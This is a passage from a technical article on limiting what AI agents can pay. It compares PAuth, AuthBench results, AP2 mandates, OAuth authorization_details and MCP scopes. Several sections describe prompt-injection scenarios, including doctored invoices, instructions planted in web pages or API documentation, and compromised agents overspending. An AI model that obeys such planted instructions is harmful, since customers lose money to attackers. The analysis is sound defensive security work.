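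Chase uses the language model only in step 2. The model has no access to web pages or other outside content, so an attacker can't reach it by planting instructions there. The program it writes must follow a restricted grammar without loops. If the model still breaks the grammar after two retries, Chase treats the task as authorizing nothing and asks the customer about every call.

PAuth doesn't solve the problem of the doctored invoice. If the customer writes "pay Merchant A's invoice", the bank can't derive the account number from the text. For values that come from a file, Sharma and colleagues use a placeholder that no actual value matches, so the bank would ask the customer. The agent can avoid this prompt by reading the invoice first and rewriting the task as "pay €123.50 to DE02 1001 0010 9307 1186 03", with the new values highlighted. The customer then reviews and signs the new text,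 which contains the attacker's account number if the invoice is doctored.

### What AuthBench measured

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on AuthBench, which has 100 tasks in banking, Slack messaging, office work, travel and shopping. They took most of the tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and wrote the five shopping tasks themselves. For each task, they replayed the correct calls and then sent hostile ones, which changed an amount or a recipient, used a tool the task didn't need, or skipped a condition.

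| | Original wording | Refined wording |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a prompt | 71 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Hostile calls blocked | 634 of 634 | 634 of 634 |

The other 29 original tasks left out some information. One was "Please check and update my rent payment for the next month," which didn't give the new rent. The refined version added the amount, 1200.00, and the subject line of the scheduled payment.

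Of the 100 tasks, 44 needed at least three calls and 26 needed at least five, so PAuth would require far fewer prompts than confirming every call. The results were the same on a second platform, OpenClaw, where the signed values were sent over a network. Translating a task cost $0.002 to $0.038 on average, depending on the model and the kind of task, and each server involved incurs this cost for its own translation.

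When PAuth blocks a call, it prompts the user for approval and never refuses the call outright. Each of the 634 hostile calls would therefore have led to a prompt, but the benchmark had no users to answer them. The benchmark shows how well the servers recognize a deviation, but a hurried customer could still approve the $301 transfer.

The perfect score is also weaker evidence about other tasks than it seems. Even if the 100 tasks were a random sample, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. They weren't random, because the same researchers designed PAuth, built the benchmark and rewrote the vague tasks. They acknowledge that the tasks are favorable, since most are unambiguous and every necessary tool is available.

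Two of the researchers also checked the slices for all 100 tasks by hand and found them correct, but one of the printed slices looks odd. In that task, the user has moved and asks the agent to change the rent payment to the new landlord's account. The slice searches for a scheduled payment that already goes to that account. Most people who have just moved would still have their payment set up to go to the old landlord, so the search would find nothing and the bank would ask for approval.

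A mistake like this only gives the customer an extra prompt. Sharma and colleagues argue that most translation errors are equally harmless, because a faulty slice would do harm only if it happened to match an attacker's amount and account number. This is convincing for amounts and payees, but less so for conditions. If Chase's model left out "over $1,000", Chase would accept a $150 payment on a $600 balance. The agent would be ordering exactly what the faulty slice describes, so no coincidence would be needed.

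### What PAuth assumes

PAuth assumes that the task is unambiguous, and Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem. But ordinary instructions are often ambiguous. In the same banking task, the user writes, "refund that 10.00 I just got from my friend." The slice selects the first incoming payment of 10.00 among the ten most recent transactions. If two people have each sent $10, the agent may refund the wrong person without asking the user.

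Every server also needs a language model that translates tasks correctly and must report its own data truthfully. The customer must review each task carefully before signing it. One review per task is less tiring than one per call, but the text may be long. Sharma and colleagues expect agents to combine more steps into each task to reduce the number of reviews, which would make the text even longer.

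The servers receive the whole text because they need it to check the agent's calls. A shop would therefore learn that the customer is willing to spend up to $80, and could use this when setting its prices.

The signed values can also become outdated. The envelope Sharma and colleagues describe contains a value and its origin but no timestamp, so a compromised agent could ask Citi for the balance on several days and submit the highest figure. They leave it to the servers to lock such values and to prevent an agent from replaying a call in another session. Their matching procedure doesn't count calls either, so Chase would need a single-use rule, as it would with a token for one payment.

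### Approving a ceiling

A simpler solution is to have the customer approve a maximum. Chase could define a type like this:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "https://bank.example/types/capped-payment",
    "creditorName": "My Citi card",
    "creditorAccount": { "id": "citi-card-4242" },
    "maximumAmount": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "400.00" },
    "maximumPayments": 1,
    "validUntil": "2026-10-09T18:00:00-04:00"
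  }
]
```

Chase can check this limit without knowing the balance, and it doesn't need a language model or a signature from Citi. The agent should pay $300. A compromised agent could pay $400, but the extra $100 would be credited to the customer's own card. Sharma and colleagues' objection to spending caps still applies, but the customer can limit the possible overpayment by choosing a cap for this particular task.

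In their integration draft of July 2026 (version 00), Liu and colleagues put such limits in a policy, using their `rego_policy` type. One example allows an operation if the amount is at most 50 and the time is before 6 p.m.

The illustration lacks a currency, payee, date and limit on the number of payments, which a real payment policy would need. If the token lasted a week, a compromised agent could make a hundred $50 payments, $5,000 in total, without breaking the rule. A policy can limit the total amount spent, but the payment API then has to keep a running total and supply it each time it evaluates the policy.

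The draft also needs to clarify how policies and scopes work together. It describes the scope as an outer boundary but says the policy takes precedence if both are present. A bank would have to decide whether to allow a payment that the policy permits but the scope excludes, and refusing it would be safer.

### A signed mandate for one purchase

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, uses signed documents called mandates. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. AP2's documentation was at version 0.2 in late August 2026. The first versions mainly support card payments, with instant bank transfers planned for later.

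A purchase involves two mandates. The checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate shows the payment side what the agent may pay. A hash of the merchant's signed cart links them. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives this procedure for a purchase that the user approves directly:

1. The agent assembles a cart, and the merchant signs it.
2. The agent prepares both mandates and sends them to the trusted surface, a confirmation screen that must not use a language model.
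3. The user sees the items and the price and confirms, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface signs both mandates.
4. The credential provider, such as the user's digital wallet, checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token for this purchase.
5. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the cart and starts the payment. The merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts.

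The result is similar to an approval with exact `authorization_details`, but the merchant and the payment companies can each check a signature without contacting an authorization server. AP2 treats every language model as a potential attacker because its designers consider prompt injection infeasible to prevent.

In one version of the protocol, the company that provides the agent shows the mandates to the user and then signs them with its own key instead of the user's. Merchants and wallets then have to trust that company to show the mandates accurately and keep the key away from the agent. If the user later denies having approved a purchase, this signature is weaker evidence than one from a key that only the user controls.

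### Standing instructions

Before going offline, a user might also ask an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. For such tasks, the user signs open mandates, which contain limits and the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs closed mandates for that purchase with its own key and presents both the open and closed mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the merchant and the credential provider to check the purchase against every limit.

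The documentation defines limits such as these:

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Amount of one payment | at most $200 |
| Total budget | $1,000 |
| Repetition | monthly, at most 12 times |
| Payee | one merchant from a list |
| Items | one pair of shoes, in red or blue |
| Payment date | from 31 March to 30 April 2026 |

In a sample purchase, the user allows an agent to spend up to $200 on one model of sneaker from one merchant, and the mandates expire after an hour. The agent buys the sneakers for $199. AP2 recommends the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish the task, but an agent waiting for a price to drop may need weeks.

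A merchant or wallet must treat any limit it doesn't recognize as unmet, much as RFC 9396 requires servers to reject unknown fields. It can then return an error that brings the user back to approve the finished cart.

The documentation is inconsistent about units. It defines the limit for one payment in whole cents, so the sample value 20000 means $200. Elsewhere it gives 100.50 as an example for the same field, which makes sense only in dollars. A wallet that followed the second example would interpret 20000 as $20,000.

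### Who keeps count

An open mandate meant for one purchase also authorizes a second purchase within the same limits, unless someone tracks whether it has been used. AP2 puts most of this responsibility on the agent's side. The agent must not reuse the mandate unless it has received a signed receipt showing that the first attempt failed. The credential provider, the card network and the payment processor may reject a repeated use, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

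AP2 suggests that ordinary code, not a language model, should control the agent's signing key. This would keep a model misled by a web page from buying twice, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who has taken over the agent's computer and can use the key directly. In the sneaker example, the merchant and item are limited, so the attack would leave the user with extra pairs of the right sneakers. An open mandate that covers many products and several merchants gives an attacker more choice.

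A budget requires a running total, which is harder to keep when several companies are involved. Suppose a user sets a budget of $1,000 and allows the agent to use either of two cards from different providers. If each provider counts only its own payments, the agent can spend $2,000.

EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications for chip cards, addresses this problem in a draft framework that was open for comment until 30 September 2026. According to the draft, recurring purchases and cumulative budgets may need a shared record that several participants can access. EMVCo proposes "Intent Services", where participants in a payment could register, look up and manage what the customer has authorized. Such a service could detect the second $1,000, but it would collect a lot of information about the customer's purchases.

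A bank that enforces `authorization_details` for payments from its own accounts has a simpler task because every payment passes through its systems, so it can track the total itself.

### One purchase under each method

These methods can be compared on one of the AuthBench shopping tasks. The customer wants the agent to buy a shop's cheapest item, for no more than $80, and pay by transfer to the shop's account. The agent makes four calls: it lists the products, adds one to the cart, reads the cart total and pays. Suppose the total is $50 and the customer has $3,000 in the bank.

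The table below shows the most a compromised agent could spend without another prompt. It assumes the customer reads every prompt, the servers enforce the approved limits, and an approval for one payment works only once. It leaves out the initial login to each service.

| Method | Prompts | Most the agent can spend |
|---|---|---|
| The scope `payments` | 1, at the start | $3,000, to anyone |
| Confirming every call | 4, during the task | $50, to the shop |
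| Exact payment in `authorization_details` | 1, when the agent knows the total | $50, to the shop |
| One payment of up to $80 to the shop | 1, at the start | $80, to the shop |
| A policy with only "at most $80, before 6 p.m." | 1, at the start | $3,000, to anyone |
| AP2, fixed purchase | 1, at checkout | $50, for this cart |
| AP2, standing instruction for this shop, up to $80 | 1, at the start | $80, or more if the payment side accepts repeats |
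| PAuth | 1, to review the task | the cart total, normally $50 |

Confirming every call protects the customer against a wrong payment no better than confirming only the payment, because the three additional prompts concern the product list and the cart, where no money is spent. An agent can therefore avoid most of the prompts in this task without PAuth by asking only before it spends money.

The exact methods require the customer to respond when the agent reaches the checkout. If the customer is asleep, the item may sell out. With a ceiling, the agent can buy it right away, and the customer risks overpaying the shop by at most $30.

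The policy performs as badly as the scope, although it looks specific. It limits each payment to $80 but not the total, so a compromised agent could empty the customer's account by making 37 payments of $80 and one of $40 to its own account.

PAuth is the only method in the table that checks whether the agent chose the cheapest item. However, it may not enforce the budget as the customer intended. According to Sharma and colleagues, the bank checks that the item's price is within the budget and that the payment equals the cart total. They don't mention a check that the total is within the budget. Without one, the bank would accept a $90 payment if the cheapest item cost $75 and delivery added $15, although the customer had written, "I don't want to spend more than $80.0." An ordinary ceiling at the bank would prevent this, so the two methods work well together.

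### When the agent buys every week

The choice matters more when the agent repeats a task. Suppose it buys groceries once a week for a year, for up to $80 each time. The customer can approve the purchases one by one or several at a time:

| Purchases per approval | Prompts per year | Most the agent can spend after one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | $80 |
| 4 | 13 | $320 |
| 13 | 4 | $1,040 |
| 52 | 1 | $4,160 |

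Multiplying the two numbers in any row gives $4,160, the most the agent may spend in the year. Halving the number of prompts therefore doubles the possible loss after each one. The customer can reduce both only by lowering the $80 ceiling or buying less often.

A limit on frequency slows losses. If the bank or card provider accepts only one payment a week, a compromised agent can't spend the year's $4,160 on the first day. A customer who checks their account every 30 days would find at most five wrong payments, or $400. If the bank sends a notification after each payment, the customer could cancel the approval after losing $80. Notifications interrupt the customer less than prompts do because they don't need an answer, but a customer who stops reading them must rely on the monthly check.

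## Which servers and agent protocols support it

A bank that uses `authorization_details` to approve exact payments or spending limits needs an authorization server that accepts the parameter and an API that enforces it. Some banks and signing services have had both for years. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which agents use to reach tools on other companies' servers, still describes permissions only with scopes.

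### Use in banking and electronic signatures

Companies were using the parameter commercially before it became a standard. When the IETF approved the proposal by Lodderstedt and colleagues, its announcement listed several uses, with information from around April 2022:

| Organization | Use of `authorization_details` |
|---|---|
| Yes, a banking network with about 1,200 identity providers (services that log users in) | approving payments and electronic signatures |
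| Authlete, which makes authorization server software | supported since version 2.2; at least one customer combined it with CIBA in a commercial service |
| ConnectID | a product implementation |
| Cloud Signature Consortium | part of version 2.0 of its API for remote signing |
| The OpenID Foundation's FAPI working group | added to the baseline profile of FAPI 2, a stricter set of OAuth rules for sensitive APIs |

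The announcement doesn't say how many payments people approved this way, or whether FAPI 2 required the parameter or only allowed it. A bank choosing software in late 2026 should check the current profile and product versions, since both may have changed in the four years since the announcement.

More recently, Zehavi, who works at Raiffeisen Bank International, wrote to the OAuth mailing list before the IETF's 125th meeting that the bank already uses one part of his proposal. When its APIs reject an order, they return the complete `authorization_details` the client needs. HelseID, a Norwegian healthcare platform, contributed examples for the part that publishes type definitions, which shows interest but not that HelseID uses it. Neither the message nor the IETF's announcement gives costs, error rates or the time it took to build these systems.

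The `authorization_details` parameter is optional for most banks. The EU's rules on dynamic linking specify what the payer must see, but not how a client must describe the payment to the bank. The parameter is also optional in Auth0's CIBA requests.

### What the Model Context Protocol asks for

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the agent's software is the client, and a server offers it tools, such as a bank's `make_payment`. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the specification released on 28 July, sets the rules for permissions and makes authorization optional. A server that runs on the user's own computer and communicates through standard input and output should take its credentials from its environment instead of following these rules, which doesn't produce a consent screen.

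For an MCP server on the web, the customer approves scopes in a browser, as in ordinary OAuth. When the server refuses a call, it can name the scope it requires, such as `payments`. The client then requests that scope and includes the address of the MCP server where it will use the token. Including the address protects the customer, because a token for the bank's server doesn't work at a shop's.

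If a later call needs another scope, the server returns the error `insufficient_scope`, and the client requests the new scope along with its earlier ones. If the agent read the customer's balances in the morning and needs to make a payment in the afternoon, its new token covers both. Permissions therefore tend to grow during a session, even if the client adds only the scopes it needs at each step.

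The customer can approve some things this way but not others:

| What the customer might want to allow | Can the scopes and address express it? |
|---|---|
| The assistant may use the bank's MCP server | yes |
| It may make payments | yes |
| It may use only one of the server's tools | yes, if that tool has its own scope |
| It may pay €123.50 to Merchant A | not in a standard way |
| It may pay only once | not in a standard way |

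The third row takes some work to implement. *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, by the software company WunderGraph, describes a server with several layers of scopes. An agent needs `mcp:connect` to connect, `mcp:tools:read` to list the tools, and `mcp:tools:call` plus a tool's own scope to use it, such as `employees:write` for changing an employee's record. WunderGraph had assumed that asking for these scopes step by step was a solved problem, but found during implementation that it wasn't.

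Scopes also don't show when the person last agreed. WorkOS, which sells login software, gives the example of an agent that calls `delete_production_database` with a scope its user granted three hours earlier. The call goes through because MCP has no standard way for the server to require a person to confirm it first.

As a workaround, a bank could require a scope called `payments:large` for orders above €1,000, because the specification lets a server choose the required scopes based on the details of a call. The bank could even create a scope for a single payment, such as `payment:8b4729cc`, and have the authorization server look up and display the amount and payee. This would work only if the two servers shared the payment's details. The client would also include its old scopes in each new request, so by the eleventh payment the request would contain ten scopes for payments the agent had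 already made.

RFC 9396 isn't one of the standards the specification is based on. A client and a bank can still agree privately to use `authorization_details`, but an agent that supports only the specification won't send it.

### An exact approval behind an MCP server

The bank's customer can already get an exact approval if the MCP server asks for it. MCP governs the connection between the agent and the MCP server, while the connection from that server to the bank's payment API can follow different rules. For the invoice, it could work like this:

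1. The agent calls `make_payment` with €123.50 and Merchant A's IBAN.
2. The MCP server acts as an OAuth client of the bank and sends a CIBA request with these details.
3. The customer approves the payment on their phone.
4. The bank gives the MCP server a token for this payment only, and the MCP server orders the transfer.

The agent never holds the token that can move money, so an attacker who controls the agent can't copy it. An MCP extension for long-running operations, called Tasks, could handle the delay before the customer responds on their phone.

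The disadvantage is that the bank deals with the MCP server's operator and may not know which agent started the payment. The customer might see the operator's name on the approval screen instead of the assistant's. If the operator isn't the bank, it also sees every payment and could change the details before requesting approval. The customer would see the changed version, though.

### Proposals to change MCP

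A charter that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project adopted on 2 June 2026 listed an active working group on fine-grained authorization, with RFC 9396 as one of its subjects. Zehavi reported that this group was interested in his draft. Another group worked on scopes for individual tools.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project has since closed the separate channels and moved their topics into one general authorization group. The group's charter still includes Rich Authorization Requests, but only as a subject for discussion. The group can give feedback on a proposal but can't accept it. It first asks whether a problem is worth solving and whether the solution belongs in MCP or with another standards body.

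The Model Context Protocol project's roadmap of 22 August doesn't mention RFC 9396. In it, the project acknowledged that its authorization assumes a person approves access in a browser, while more and more agents act for users who aren't present. The project plans to work on DPoP, identities for agents that run as cloud programs, and ways to delegate narrower authority to other agents. Proposals outside the roadmap's priority areas are still possible, but reviewers turn to them last.

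The Model Context Protocol project postponed the next release of its specification from December 2026 to 30 March 2027, and the review window for that release closes in mid-January. Releases come every six months, so a proposal that misses the January deadline would have to wait until about September 2027 to enter the core specification.

An extension could come sooner. According to the Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions*, developers can start with an experimental version and change it freely. Before the maintainers review it for the beta stage, it needs a working implementation in one of MCP's official software libraries. To become stable, it normally needs two independent implementations that work together, one for clients and one for servers. Even stable extensions are off by default, so a bank couldn't assume that a customer's assistant supports one. The MCP project describes two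 official authorization extensions, one for programs that log in as themselves and one for employees' access through their company.

MCP's official Go library may already have a small part of what such an extension would need. Its documentation, as published by Tessl, lists a field for the names of the authorization details types that a server supports. A client could use it to learn that a bank has a type called `payment_initiation`, but the field doesn't contain the type's definition.

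A draft by the OpenID Foundation (2026) instead has a policy service decide whether to allow each tool call, based on the identities of the agent and its user, the resource the call affects, and other circumstances. A company could use this to block all payments above €500. But the service applies rules written in advance, so it can't determine whether a customer wants to pay a particular invoice.

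### Why an agent can't use an API it has never met

Even if MCP adopted `authorization_details` tomorrow, an agent couldn't simply connect to an unfamiliar bank and ask for a payment. RFC 9396 lets an authorization server publish a list like this:

```json
"authorization_details_types_supported": [
  "payment_initiation",
  "account_information"
]
```

The list contains only the types' names, so an agent can't tell from it whether the amount belongs in `instructedAmount` or `instructed_amount`, and the server must reject the wrong one. Trial and error wouldn't help much, because the RFC doesn't require the error message to identify the faulty field. Lodderstedt and colleagues also warn against assuming that a type's name can be used to look up its definition, even if the name is a web address.

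This has mattered little so far because developers can read a bank's manual before they write a client, and members of a network such as Yes can agree on a type once and use it everywhere. An agent that chooses its tools at run time has no developer to do this preparation for each new API.

In version 04 of his draft (June 2026), Zehavi proposes a web address, the metadata endpoint, where the authorization server publishes its definitions. The draft expires on 16 December 2026, though the OAuth working group's August version continues the proposal. A client would use the endpoint like this:

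1. The payment API refuses an order and names the type it requires.
2. The client looks up the metadata endpoint in the authorization server's general description of itself.
3. It downloads the definitions. Each must include either a JSON Schema or a link to one, and may include a version number, a description, documentation and examples.
4. It fills in an object according to the schema and requests approval.

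The schema solves the problem of field names and formats. It doesn't settle everything the bank and the client need to agree on:

| Question | Does the endpoint answer it? |
|---|---|
| Which fields must the request contain? | yes |
| How should the client write the amount? | yes, if the schema specifies a format |
| Is the amount exact or a maximum? | only if the documentation explains it |
| Does the approval cover one payment or several? | only if the type defines it |
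| May this client request payments at all? | no |
| Will objects for version 1.0 still work with version 1.1? | no, because version numbers are informational |
| How will the customer see the request? | no |

A language model could look for missing answers in the documentation, but it might read "amount" as an exact sum when the bank treats it as a maximum, and the request would still pass schema validation. An attacker who could edit the documentation might also plant instructions for the agent there. It would be safer for developers to use ordinary code for known types and have the agent ask the user before trying an unknown one.

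Raiffeisen's method doesn't require a schema, but a client that can't interpret the finished object can't check it, so the customer has to check it instead.

The client also has to identify itself to the authorization server. In MCP, it can use a URL as its identifier, and the server fetches a description of the client from that URL. A bank may still refuse to let an unknown client request payments. RFC 9396 lets a client state during registration which types of authorization details it will use, but leaves the bank to decide whether to allow them.

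### What an organization has to build

Buying an authorization server that supports RFC 9396 covers only part of the work. Lodderstedt and colleagues expect a general product to advertise the supported types, accept the parameter, store the approved details and make them available to APIs. The rest depends on what each type means, so the organization has to supply it. For the bank in the invoice example, the work would divide roughly like this:

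| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Accept, store and pass on the details | the server product |
| Define the payment type, including whether the amount is exact and how many payments it allows | the bank |
| Decide which clients may request payments | the bank |
| Write the renderer that turns the object into a readable screen | the bank |
| Let the customer choose the account to debit | the bank, with the product's extension functions |
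| Compare each order with the approval and count the payments | the payment API's developers |
| Log the request, the approval and the executed order under one identifier | the bank, across all its servers |

A buyer should therefore ask how easily a product can be extended. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that products let an organization control how users see the authorization details, change those details during approval, and combine them with earlier approvals. Combining approvals needs care. If a customer previously let an assistant read their balances and now approves a payment, the bank has to decide whether the new token also gives access to the balances. Leaving that access out is safer, and the assistant can request a separate token when it needs to read them.

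Each type needs its own approval screens, so a bank with six types, three languages, and separate screens for the web and the phone has 36 to write and test. It can keep the work manageable by starting with payments, where a mistake is expensive, and keeping scopes for APIs that only read harmless data.

Changes to a type have to reach the servers in the right order. To add a `validUntil` field, the bank should first update the payment API to enforce it, then the renderer to display it, and then the authorization server to accept and publish it. If the authorization server is updated first, a customer could approve a payment "until Friday" that the agent can still make on Monday. To remove the field, the bank should reverse the order, and the payment API should keep checking it until the last token that contains it has expired.
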